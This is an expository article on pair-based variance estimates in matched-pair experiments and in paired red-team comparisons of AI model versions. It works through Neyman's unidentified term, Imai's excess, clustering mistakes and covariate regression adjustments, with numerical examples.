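# Conservative variance estimates in paired experiments and in paired red-team comparisons of AI models

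## Paired comparisons, standard errors and the two things an interval can be about

In a paired comparison, each observation under one condition is matched with an observation under the other, and the analyst works with the differences within pairs. Ding (2014) notes in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* that Ronald Fisher used this design in 1935 on Charles Darwin's data about cross- and self-fertilised corn. AI developers now use it to test whether a new version of a language model resists misuse better than the old one, by giving both versions the same hostile prompts.

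Paired experiments and paired red-team comparisons both produce an average difference with an interval around it, and analysts commonly compute the interval from the same formula. In experiments, this formula tends to overstate the uncertainty when the treatment works better in some pairs than in others. A comparison of two model versions involves no treatment or random assignment, so this finding may not carry over.

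### The two settings

In a matched-pair experiment, the researcher sorts the units (patients, classrooms, villages) into similar pairs. A coin toss then decides which member of each pair receives the treatment, and the other serves as the control. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, give a real example with eight pairs of classrooms. One classroom in each pair watched *The Electric Company*, an American children's television programme. Those classrooms' later test scores were on average 13.4 points higher than the control classrooms' scores.

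Statisticians describe each unit by two potential outcomes, its result with the treatment and its result without. A classroom that would score 70 after the programme and 60 without it has a treatment effect of 10. Nobody can observe both scores, since the classroom either watches the programme or does not. Pairing only partly solves this problem. If the partner classroom would score 74 with the programme and 64 without, its effect is also 10. When the coin toss assigns the first classroom to the programme, the researcher records 70 − 64 = 6. When it assigns the second, the researcher records 74 − 60 = 14. Any one experiment therefore yields 6 or 14, although the two possible results average to the true effect of 10. Ding gives the general rule that the within-pair difference is an unbiased estimate of the average effect in that pair.

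Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers at first wanted descriptions of what could go wrong. Increasingly they want numbers, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals or prompts for which a judge scores the response as the undesired behaviour. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches the response for certain words, or another language model. It scores a successful attack as 1 and an unsuccessful one as 0, so a 1 means the model failed.

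A paired red-team comparison gives two versions of a model the same adversarial prompts and takes the difference between their scores on each prompt. Developers routinely compare versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compared the new model's results on a standard set of safety evaluations with those of its predecessors. On single-message harmful requests, the new model gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. A reader needs a measure of uncertainty to distinguish such a regression from chance.

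In this setting, both versions answer every prompt, so the tester is missing neither score. Chance enters instead because a language model normally generates text with some randomness, and the same version may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. A run is one generated and scored response of one version to one prompt. Each run has a probability of failure, but the tester never sees it directly and observes only a score of 0 or 1.

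### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. A score that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has mean 0.5 and is always 0.5 away from it, so its variance is 0.25. Averaging independent scores reduces the variance, so the mean of 1,445 such scores has variance 0.25/1,445, or about 0.00017. Its square root, about 0.013, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates.

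A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is 2.6 percentage points in the case just described. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten models on one set of 1,445 prompts, reports the same margin for a model whose accuracy is near 50%.

For a difference between partners the calculation starts from the differences themselves. Write $d_i$ for the difference in pair $i$, $\bar d$ for the average difference and $n$ for the number of pairs. The pair-based variance estimate is the sample variance of the differences divided by the number of pairs:

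$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

If the differences on four prompts are −1, 0, 0 and −1, their average is −0.5. Each difference lies 0.5 away from the average, so the squared deviations add up to 1 and $\hat V$ is 1/12, or 0.083. The standard error is the square root of $\hat V$, 0.29.

Ding gives this formula for matched-pair experiments. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, gives an algebraically identical formula for two models that answer the same questions, with each question taking the place of a pair.

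Both literatures recommend using the pairs because the variation that partners share cancels in the subtraction. For the eight pairs of classrooms Athey and Imbens report a standard error of 4.6 from the pair-based formula, against 7.8 from a formula that ignores the pairing. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two models' scores, divided by the number of questions. The saving is therefore large when the models find the same questions hard. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but Miller's own formula gives a half.)

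With a standard error of 4.6, the 95% interval for the television programme runs from 4.4 to 22.4 points. This uses the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96, but eight pairs is a small sample for it. Student's t-distribution, which allows for small samples, gives a multiplier of 2.36 and a wider interval, from about 2.5 to 24.3 points.

An interval's coverage is the share of repetitions of the whole study in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain it in 95 repetitions out of 100. Whether it does depends on the variance estimate, because the analyst must estimate from one study how much the result would vary over many. A variance estimate is conservative if, on average, it is at least as large as the true variance. The excess is the average amount by which it is larger.

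Suppose the true variance of an estimate is 16 but the variance estimate is 25. The reported standard error is then 5 instead of 4, which makes the interval a quarter too wide and raises its coverage from 95% to about 98.6%. If the variance estimate were 9, the reported standard error would be 3 and coverage would fall to about 86%. In *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2024) count an interval as valid but conservative when its coverage in large samples is at least 0.95.

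Most statisticians would rather have an interval that is too wide than one that is too narrow, and that preference is easy to defend when the claim is that a new drug works. In safety testing, however, an interval that is too wide can hide a real improvement or a real deterioration between two versions of a model.

### Two targets

An interval's coverage is defined only once the analyst has said what quantity the interval is supposed to cover. Statisticians call this target the estimand. A test made of a list of questions has two candidates, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

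Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 large language models on three benchmarks. *New Report*, a NIST web article about the work, shows intervals for one of the benchmarks, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also allow for the choice of questions, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to the article, the intervals this gives for a single model's accuracy are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

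The same division gives two targets for a comparison of two versions. The fixed-set target is the average difference between the versions on only the prompts in the test set. All the uncertainty about it comes from within-prompt variance, the variance of a score across repeated runs of the same version on the same prompt, so endless runs of both versions on each prompt would eliminate it. The population target is the average difference over a wider population of prompts from which the test prompts are assumed to be drawn. Some uncertainty about this target would remain even after endless runs, because another draw would have given different prompts.

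Published papers use both targets. Miller imagines the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population", which makes the population the natural target. Chouldechova and colleagues also treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability over a distribution of harmful prompts. They compare it to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. The difference is a fact about the patients in the trial, and calling the new treatment superior means making an inference from them to other patients.

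*The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of how to reword the safety instructions given to a model, explicitly treats the prompt set as fixed. Its experimenters run the whole set several times under each wording, subtract one wording's attack success rate from the other's within each repetition, and calculate the interval from the spread of those differences. The paper describes the result as a test of robustness to the randomness of generation rather than to the choice of prompts.

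The results of an experiment can be read in the same two ways. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (2017) distinguishes two parameters that a researcher might want, the sample average treatment effect for the units in the trial and the population average treatment effect for a population they came from. The sample effect is uncertain even when the researcher has observed every unit. Athey and Imbens give the example of ten people, five of whom receive a new treatment at random. Even if those ten are the entire population of interest, the average effect on them remains unknown because the researcher sees only one of each person's two potential outcomes.

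Bai and colleagues connect the two readings by arguing that the population reading approximates the case where the units tested are a negligible fraction of all the units that matter. Two hundred test prompts out of the millions that attackers might write are an example. A company that cares about only 200 particular requests and tests all of them is at the other extreme.

### A running example

A small invented case shows how the two targets and the formula fit together. A tester has 200 prompts. Half are direct requests, which ask for something harmful in plain words. The other half are role-play prompts, which wrap the request in a fictional scene. The developer has trained the new version to see through the fiction and has left its handling of direct requests as it was. The true probabilities of failure, which the tester does not know, are these:

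| Prompt type | Number of prompts | Old version fails | New version fails | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Role-play | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| All prompts | 200 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The fixed-set target is −0.20, meaning that the new version's true attack success rate on these 200 prompts is 20 percentage points lower. The true difference is zero on half of the prompts and −0.40 on the rest. This variation in the true difference from prompt to prompt, or in a true treatment effect from pair to pair, is called effect heterogeneity.

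The population target depends on the population the prompts were drawn from. If direct requests and role-play are equally common in that population, the target is also −0.20. If role-play makes up 45% of the population and a random draw happened to include 100 role-play prompts instead of the expected 90, the target is −0.18. The tester's estimate is the same in both cases.

With one run per version, the tester sees 200 differences, each −1, 0 or 1. If the runs are independent, a role-play prompt gives −1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, when the old version fails and the new one holds. It gives 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 0 otherwise. The versions do not differ on direct requests, but about 9 of those 100 prompts will still show −1 and about 9 will show 1 by chance. The tester therefore cannot tell from a single −1 whether it reflects the new training or chance.

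To put an interval around the average of these 200 numbers, the tester would normally use the pair-based variance estimate, as Miller recommends. Athey and Imbens call the same estimate conservative when the target is the average effect over the pairs in the trial, and acceptable when the pairs are a random draw from a large population. Their reasoning assumes that a coin toss decides which unit in each pair is treated, and that one potential outcome is unseen for every unit. The tester tosses no coin and has a score from both versions on every prompt, which leaves open whether the estimate errs in the same way here.

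## Why the usual variance estimate in a matched-pair experiment is too large

### A term that no data reveal

In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman analysed field trials that compared crop varieties by their average yields on parallel plots. He treated every plot's potential outcomes as fixed numbers, so the only source of chance was the random assignment of varieties to plots. The target is then the average effect on the units in the experiment, and the variance describes how much the estimate would vary across repeated random assignments of the same units. *Variance identification and efficiency analysis in randomized experiments under the matched-pair design* (Imai, 2008) reviews Neyman's analysis and extends it to matched pairs.

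The formula is easiest to state for a block, a group of similar units within which the researcher assigns the treatment at random. Suppose that a block has $n$ units, of which $n_1$ receive the treatment and $n_0$ do not. The estimated effect $\hat\tau$ is the treated units' average outcome minus the control units' average outcome, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\tau)=\frac{1}{n_0}\,S_0^2+\frac{1}{n_1}\,S_1^2-\frac{1}{n}\,S_\tau^2$$

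Here $S_1^2$ is the sample variance of the outcomes that all $n$ units would have with the treatment, $S_0^2$ is the same for their outcomes without it, and $S_\tau^2$ is the sample variance of the units' individual effects. We can estimate $S_1^2$ from the treated units and $S_0^2$ from the control units, but we can't estimate $S_\tau^2$ because we never observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. Chattopadhyay and Imbens (2025), in *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments*, call this term "not identifiable", meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

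A pair is a block with one unit in each group, like the two classrooms from the previous section. The first would score 70 with the television programme and 60 without it, and the second would score 74 and 64. Both $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ are 8 and the effects are equal, so the variance is 8 + 8 − 0 = 16. The two possible estimates are 6 and 14, each 4 away from the true effect of 10, which also gives a variance of 16.

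If the two scores without the programme were exchanged, the first classroom would score 64 and the second 60. $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ would each still be 8, but the effects would be 6 and 14, so $S_\tau^2$ would be 32 and the variance would be 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. The difference would be 10 whichever classroom the coin selected. Someone who knew all four scores, but not which control score belonged to which classroom, could not tell whether the variance was 16 or 0.

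Because the data can't be used to estimate $r$, the correlation between the units' two potential outcomes, Neyman concluded that "it is necessary to take r = 1". For given values of $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$, the variance is greatest when $r$ is 1, as in the first version of the classroom example. Researchers today usually leave out the last term, which can only reduce the variance, so their estimate is either right on average or too large.

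This remedy is not available with pairs, because calculating a sample variance for the treated or control units takes at least two of them, and a pair has only one of each. Pashley and Miratrix (2017), in *Insights on Variance Estimation for Blocked and Matched Pairs Designs*, attribute the difficulty of analyzing matched pairs to this fact. Researchers therefore estimate the variance from the differences between pairs, which include any variation in the treatment effect.

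### The excess, step by step

Let $B$ be the number of pairs (the previous section wrote $n$, which here counts units). The observed difference in pair $i$ is $d_i$. Over the coin toss it has an average of $\tau_i$, the true average effect in that pair, and a variance of $v_i$. The coin tosses in different pairs are independent, so the true variance of the average difference $\bar d$ is

$$V=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i$$

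The pair-based variance estimate $\hat V$ is the sum of the squared deviations $(d_i-\bar d)^2$, divided by $B(B-1)$. To find its average value, first rewrite the sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}(d_i-\bar d)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{B}d_i^2-B\bar d^{\,2}$$

The average of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. On average, then, $d_i^2$ equals $v_i+\tau_i^2$, and $\bar d^{\,2}$ equals $V+\bar\tau^2$, where $\bar\tau$ is the average of the pair effects. Substituting these values gives

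$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B}(d_i-\bar d)^2\Big]=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i-BV\Big)+\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\tau_i^2-B\bar\tau^2\Big)$$

Since the $v_i$ add up to $B^2V$, the first bracket is $B(B-1)V$. The second bracket is the sum of the squared deviations of the pair effects from their mean. Division by $B(B-1)$ then gives Imai's result:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]=V+\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(\tau_i-\bar\tau)^2$$

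The second term is the excess. It is positive unless every pair has the same average effect, in which case it is zero. Imai derives it at greater length from the individual potential outcomes, but we need to assume only that the differences are independent and that each has its own mean.

Adding pairs does not reduce the bias relative to the true variance. The excess is the sample variance of the pair effects divided by $B$, and the true variance is the average of the $v_i$ divided by $B$, so their ratio does not depend on $B$. If the sample variance of the pair effects equals the average coin-toss variance $v_i$, the estimate is on average twice the true variance, whether the experiment has 50 pairs or 5,000. The standard error is then about 41% too large, and in a large experiment the nominal 95% interval covers the true effect about 99.4% of the time.

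### Four pairs with no uncertainty

In an extreme case, the whole estimate is excess. For example, an experiment might have four pairs of patients, identical within each pair, with a relapse scored as 1 and no relapse as 0. In two pairs, the patients stay well with or without the drug, so its effect on them is 0. In the other two, the patients relapse without the drug and stay well with it, so its effect on them is −1.

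Four coin tosses have 16 possible outcomes, and all of them produce the same differences: 0, 0, −1 and −1. The estimated effect is always −0.5, which is also the true average effect, so the true variance is 0. The worked example in the previous section had the same four differences, so the pair-based variance estimate is again 1/12, with a standard error of 0.29. The entire variance estimate is excess. With the multiplier 1.96, the interval runs from −1.07 to 0.07, which includes zero even though the estimated effect is exactly right.

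The researcher cannot discover this from the results. Imagine four other pairs, each made up of one patient whom the drug would save from a relapse and one who would stay well with or without it. If the first patient gets the drug in the coin toss, neither relapses and the difference is 0. If the second gets it, the first relapses and the difference is −1. Every pair has the same average effect, −0.5, so all the variation in the differences comes from the coin toss. The true variance is 1/16, and the pair-based estimate is correct on average. This experiment will also often produce the differences 0, 0, −1 and −1.

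Imai also derives lower and upper limits on the true variance, both of which can be estimated from data. These limits help little with the four pairs of identical patients, where they are 0 and 0.125. The upper limit is looser than the usual estimate of 0.083, although Imai presents it as tighter.

### Why some statisticians prefer larger blocks

When every block has at least two treated and two control units, the researcher can estimate $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ inside each block and does not need to compare blocks with one another. The excess is then only the term that the estimate leaves out. For blocks of $n_k$ units in an experiment with $N$ units altogether, it is

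$$\sum_{k}\Big(\frac{n_k}{N}\Big)^2\frac{S_{\tau,k}^2}{n_k}$$

where $S_{\tau,k}^2$ is the sample variance of the individual effects within block $k$. Fogarty (2017), in *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified experiments*, draws out the contrast. In larger blocks, differences in effect between blocks do no harm, and the estimate is unbiased as long as the effect is constant within each block. In pairs, differences between pairs are exactly what inflates the estimate. (Fogarty's printed formula for larger blocks lacks the division by block size, which Pashley and Miratrix include.)

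Suppose the eight patients are split into two blocks, one with the four whom the drug does not affect and one with the four whom it helps, and two patients in each block are treated at random. The true variance is still 0, but now the estimate is also 0, because within each block all treated patients have the same outcome and so do all controls. If each block instead held two patients of each type, the estimate would exceed the true variance by 1/24 on average.

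The comparison becomes less favourable to blocks when the patients differ in how ill they are. Suppose that in one of the two unaffected pairs both patients relapse whatever treatment they get. In the paired design, the true variance is still 0 and the estimate is still 1/12. In the design with two blocks, however, both of the patients who are bound to relapse may now get the drug, or neither may, so the true variance rises to 1/12 and the estimate is right on average. The two designs therefore give the same variance estimate on average, although the paired one is perfectly precise.

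The disagreement in the literature follows this trade-off. Pairing is attractive because it can make the true variance very small. Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, proves that a certain matched-pair design has the highest precision of all stratified designs that give each unit an even chance of treatment. Partners do have to be alike, as a small example of Imai's demonstrates. Four units score 1, 2, 3 and 4 with or without treatment. Assigning two of them to treatment at random gives a variance of 5/3. Pairing the neighbours (1 with 2, and 3 with 4) lowers it to 1/2, while pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 raises it to 5/2. (Imai prints 2/3 for the good pairing, but the four possible estimates, −1, 0, 0 and 1, have a variance of 1/2.)

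But paired designs are harder to analyse. Writing in 1997 about trials that randomise whole communities, Neil Klar and Allan Donner objected, among other things, that a paired design offers no test of whether the effect is the same everywhere. According to Fogarty, they favoured designs with at least two treated and two control units in every stratum, and Guido Imbens gave the same advice in 2011. Athey and Imbens likewise recommend strata that are small but larger than pairs, because a researcher cannot estimate variances within a pair.

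Imai, King and Nall (2009), in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, reject Klar and Donner's objections and recommend pairing whenever it is feasible. They base their case on trials like the evaluation of Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance programme. Imai's article analyses 50 pairs of health districts from that trial and estimates that encouragement to enrol raised the share of households with catastrophic health costs by 1.27 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.69. The estimated variance was 0.48, against 0.91 for a design without pairs. Pairing therefore nearly halved the estimated variance in this trial, even though the 0.48 includes any overestimate.

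That is good evidence for pairing when partners are closely alike, as in Mexico, where the correlation within pairs was 0.48. But Fogarty's concern still applies to experiments in which the matching characteristics also predict the size of the effect. In those experiments, overestimating the variance can cancel the precision gained by pairing, unless the researcher replaces the usual variance estimate with a better one.

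### Why an upward error is acceptable

In *A New Design-Based Variance Estimator for Finely Stratified Experiments*, Bai, Romano and colleagues (2025) study the usual confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. They prove that, as the experiment grows, the interval's limiting coverage is at least 95% if and only if the variance estimate is not too small on average. The variance estimate can be too large, but any average shortfall must become negligible compared with the true variance.

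The theorem needs three mild conditions. No single unit may have an outcome so extreme that it dominates the average. The true variance must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of units. The variance estimate must settle close to its own average, so that its error is a steady bias rather than noise. The four pairs of identical patients violate the second condition because their true variance is zero, but the interval always contains the true effect in that case.

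The theorem relies on the error of the estimated effect being approximately normal in a large experiment. Dividing this error by the estimated standard error gives an approximately normal variable whose variance is the true variance divided by the average estimated variance. The variable is within 1.96 of zero at least 95% of the time exactly when that ratio is at most 1.

Combined with Neyman's unidentified term, this leaves little room for a more exact estimate. If the two sets of patients each had thousands of pairs, about half of the differences in either experiment would be 0 and half would be −1. The true variance is zero when the pairs consist of identical patients, and it equals the pair-based estimate when each pair mixes a patient whom the drug helps with one who needs no help. An analyst who has only the differences must use the same variance estimate for both. An estimate small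 enough to be accurate for the identical patients would give the mixed pairs intervals of almost no width, which would nearly always miss the true effect, so the only safe choice is the larger value. An analyst who also knows the patients' characteristics may be able to estimate the variance more exactly.

### When chance also selects the units

Everything so far concerns a fixed set of units. If we want to estimate the average effect in a wider population, whether the usual variance estimate is too large depends on how the units entered the experiment.

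Suppose that the researcher draws existing pairs, such as twins, at random from a very large population of pairs. The estimated effect now varies both because of the coin tosses and because the draw may include pairs with unusually large or small effects. The draw adds the population variance of the pair effects divided by $B$ to the variance of the estimated effect, and this addition exactly equals the average excess in the pair-based variance estimate. Imai concludes that the pair-based variance estimate is unbiased when the target is the population average effect. For example, if the four pairs of identical patients came from a population in which the drug helps half of all pairs, another draw might well contain one or three pairs that the drug helps. The average effect in a draw of four has a variance of 1/16, and the pair-based variance estimate also averages 1/16 over many draws.

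In most experiments, though, the researcher recruits individual units and then pairs them by covariates such as age or earlier test scores. In *Inference in Experiments with Matched Pairs*, Bai, Romano and Shaikh (2019) study this case, assuming that the units are a random sample and that paired units have nearly equal covariates. They find that the paired t-test, which uses the pair-based variance estimate, is again conservative. The test has the correct error rate in large samples only if the average effect does not change with the covariates.

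The usual estimate is too large because it treats each pair as a single draw of the covariate, although a pair contains two independently drawn patients. Let $h$ be the variance of the average effect across values of the covariate, such as age. Sampling $2B$ patients from the population adds $h/(2B)$ to the true variance, but the pair-based formula adds $h/B$, which is too large by $h/(2B)$.

This also means that in large samples the estimate cannot exceed twice the true variance, however strongly the effect depends on age, though there is no such limit for a fixed set of pairs. When the estimate is twice the true variance, a test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time does so about 0.6% of the time. In simulations with 100 pairs, Bai, Romano and Shaikh found false rejection rates close to 5% when the effect was constant and far below 5% when it varied strongly with the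 covariates. When the effect varied strongly, the test also had little power to detect real effects.

Few field experiments satisfy either sampling model. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors in Paired and Small-Strata Experiments?*, examined 15 economic experiments with pairs or small strata and found that only one had sampled its units from a larger population. The others used volunteers, or places where the research was convenient. The Mexican trial is similar, since political and administrative constraints ruled out a random choice of districts. The fixed-set reading is the right one for such experiments, and under it the full excess applies. Researchers can call the pair-based estimate unbiased only if they assume a random draw of pairs that did not take place.

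### A common mistake that halves the variance

The same survey found an error in the opposite direction. Many paired experiments assign the treatment to whole villages or schools but collect data on individuals. Economists usually analyse them with a regression that includes pair fixed effects (a separate constant for each pair) and cluster the standard errors. Clustering allows for any correlation between observations in the same group but assumes that different groups are independent. Most researchers cluster by the unit they randomized, such as the village.

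Treatment assignments within a pair are not independent, because if one village receives the treatment the other cannot. When both villages have the same number of observations and the regression includes a constant for each pair, the deviation $d_i-\bar d$ splits evenly between the treated village and the control. Clustering by pair adds the two halves before squaring, which gives $(d_i-\bar d)^2$, while clustering by village squares each half before adding, which gives $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$ of that amount. The village-clustered variance is therefore exactly half the pair-clustered variance, which equals the pair-based variance estimate apart from a factor of $(B-1)/B$.

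If the effect is the same in every pair, the pair-clustered figure is about right and the village-clustered figure is half the true variance. When there is no effect, a 5% test using the village-clustered figure then rejects the null 16.5% of the time, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true effect only about 83.5% of the time. As long as neither village in a pair has more than twice as many observations as the other, the village-clustered figure is between 1/2 and 5/9 of the pair-clustered one. If the effect varies between pairs, the pair-clustered figure is too large, and halving it offsets some or all of the excess. If the excess equals the true variance, half of the inflated estimate is correct, but nobody can tell from the data whether this is the case.

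In the 2021 version of their paper, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar checked the prediction on data from a microfinance experiment with 81 pairs of Moroccan villages. They took 82 recorded outcomes, assumed that the treatment had no effect on any of them, and simulated 1,000 random assignments for each. All the tests had a nominal error rate of 5%:

| Clustering | Pair fixed effects | False positives, 81 pairs | False positives, 20 pairs |
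|---|---|---|---|
| By pair | Yes | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| By pair | No | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| By village | Yes | 17.2% | 18.5% |
| By village | No | 1.3% | 2.0% |

Without pair fixed effects, clustering by village makes the variance estimate too large rather than too small, because the estimate includes differences between pairs that the paired design removes from the comparison.

The mistake has affected published findings. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found eight paired experiments of this type in an economics journal and a trial registry. All eight articles clustered by unit, and six of them used pair fixed effects in every regression. The 2021 version covers a slightly different set of articles, with 372 regressions that include pair fixed effects. These articles reported 162 effects significant at the 5% level, and clustering by pair left an estimated 109. For the 240 regressions with public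 data, reanalysis reduced the number of significant effects from 110 to 74. For the other 132, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar applied the average ratio from the public data and projected a drop from 52 to 35.

The same problem occurs, to a lesser degree, when strata are slightly larger than pairs. In simulations that clustered by unit, the false-positive rate was 7.9% with five units per stratum and 6.2% with ten.

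The problem disappears when each unit supplies a single observation. The regression then has about half as many constants as observations, and most statistical software corrects for this by roughly doubling the variance, which offsets the halving. Clustering by pair with the same correction would double an estimate that didn't need it, making the interval too wide.

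## How statisticians have reduced the excess in experiments

An experimenter whose interval is wider than necessary can keep the average difference $\bar d$ as the effect estimate and use a less conservative estimate of its variance. This reduces the excess but leaves the true variance $V$ unchanged. Alternatively, the experimenter can lower $V$ by replacing $\bar d$ with an effect estimate that varies less from one set of coin tosses to another.

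Improving the variance estimate is easy to confuse with improving the effect estimate, because both require covariates (characteristics recorded before the treatment, such as age or an earlier test score) and both usually involve a regression. But a better variance estimate needs the average of a covariate over the two partners in a pair, while a better effect estimate needs the difference in that covariate between them.

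### Regressing the pair differences on covariates

The excess comes from variation in the treatment effect between pairs. If a covariate predicts which pairs have large effects, the analyst can remove the predictable part of that variation from the variance estimate. Fogarty does this with an ordinary regression.

For each pair, the analyst averages the covariate over the two partners and subtracts the mean of these averages over all pairs. Write $x_i$ for the result, which is zero on average. The analyst then fits a straight line to the differences $d_i$, choosing the intercept and the slope $\hat\beta$ that make the squared errors as small as possible. Because $x_i$ averages zero, the intercept is exactly $\bar d$, so the effect estimate has not changed. The error left over in each pair is the residual:

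$$e_i=d_i-\bar d-\hat\beta x_i$$

The pair-based variance estimate adds up the squares of $d_i-\bar d$. The squares of $e_i$ have a smaller total, but they are slightly too small, because the line lies closer to the differences that determined it than the true relationship would. Statisticians measure this pull by the leverage of each pair, which with one covariate is

$$h_i=\frac{1}{B}+\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

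Dividing each residual by one minus the leverage makes up for the pull, and the variance estimate becomes

$$\hat V_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}\Big)^2$$

Statistical software reports the square root of this quantity as the "HC3" standard error of the intercept. Fogarty also gives a version that corrects each $d_i$ before the regression, by dividing it by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$. Without covariates, that version equals the pair-based estimate.

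To see what happens to the excess, take the average of the squared residuals over all possible coin tosses:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B}e_i^2\Big]=\sum_{i=1}^{B}(1-h_i)v_i+\sum_{i=1}^{B}r_i^2$$

As before, $v_i$ is the variance that the coin toss produces in pair $i$. The residual $r_i$ is what the same regression would leave if the analyst could run it on the true pair effects $\tau_i$. The leverage correction restores the first sum to about $B^2V$. The second sum is the remaining excess, which measures how far the pair effects lie from a line rather than from their mean. In a large experiment, a covariate that accounts for 80% of the variance of the pair effects therefore removes about 80% of the excess.

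The estimate stays conservative even if the effect does not follow a straight line. A badly chosen line leaves a larger sum of $r_i^2$, but a sum of squares cannot be negative. The argument requires $x_i$ to be the same however the coins fall. Pair averages meet this condition because both partners count equally, whichever receives the treatment. The analyst must also choose the covariates without looking at the results.

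A covariate can help an analyst distinguish the two sets of four pairs from the previous section, which is impossible from the differences alone. Suppose that a blood test taken before the trial gives 1 for patients at risk of a relapse and 0 for the others. In the pairs of identical patients, the pair averages are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the differences are 0, 0, −1 and −1. The line fits perfectly, so the variance estimate is zero, which is the true variance. In the mixed pairs, each with one patient at risk, every pair average is 0.5. Because the average doesn't vary, the analyst uses the pair-based estimate instead, which is correct on average for those pairs.

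One of Fogarty's numerical examples is relevant to the dispute over whether to use pairs or larger blocks. In it, 80 people form 40 pairs, the two people in each pair have the same value of a covariate $x$ between 0.25 and 10, and the treatment effect is $100+10x$. The true variance of the average difference is 5.00, but the pair-based estimate averages 26.35. (Fogarty prints 21.35, which is the excess alone.) Regression on $x$ lowers the average to 5.26 with the HC3 version and 5.09 with the other version. For the same people in 20 blocks of four, the true variance is 5.65 and the usual estimate averages 5.68, so pairs with a good regression give the shorter interval. If the researcher has recorded only a distorted covariate, $e^{x/3}$, the two regression estimates average 8.76 and 7.12 respectively, and blocks of four would have been better.

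Adding covariates also enlarges the corrections, because the leverages always add up to the number of coefficients in the regression. When Fogarty added the square and cube of $x$ to the correct regression, the lower of the two averages rose from 5.09 to 5.52. The regression estimate is guaranteed to be no larger than the pair-based one only in large experiments.

A second simulation has 60 pairs and 40 groups of three, with effects that depend on curved functions of five covariates. The true variance averages 0.0401. The counterpart of the pair-based estimate averages 0.437, which makes intervals 3.3 times as wide as they need to be. A regression on the correct functions lowers the average estimate to 0.0460, which makes the intervals about 7% too wide. A regression on ten covariates in raw form, five of them irrelevant, lowers it to 0.108, which makes them about 64% too wide. Even this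 misspecified regression removes most of the excess, though effects in this simulation vary far more than in most real trials.

The gain in real data was much smaller. For the eight pairs of classrooms in the television experiment, Fogarty used the earlier reading scores and their squares as covariates. The standard error fell from 4.6 to 4.34 with the HC3 version and to 4.2 with the other version. A weaker leverage correction gave 3.57, but Fogarty warns that this figure may be too low. With a multiplier of 1.96 and a standard error of 4.2, the interval runs from 5.2 to 21.6 points instead of 4.4 to 22.4. This gain nearly disappears when the analyst allows for the small sample. Three fitted coefficients leave five degrees of freedom, for which Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.57. The margin is then 10.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the pair-based estimate, which has a multiplier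 of 2.36.

### Comparing each pair with a similar pair

A regression works well only if the analyst guesses roughly how the effect depends on the covariates. In 2008, Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens proposed a method that avoids this guess by comparing each pair with a similar pair. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2021), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, study a simplified version for a fixed set of units. The analyst sorts the pairs by their average on a covariate and joins the first pair with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.

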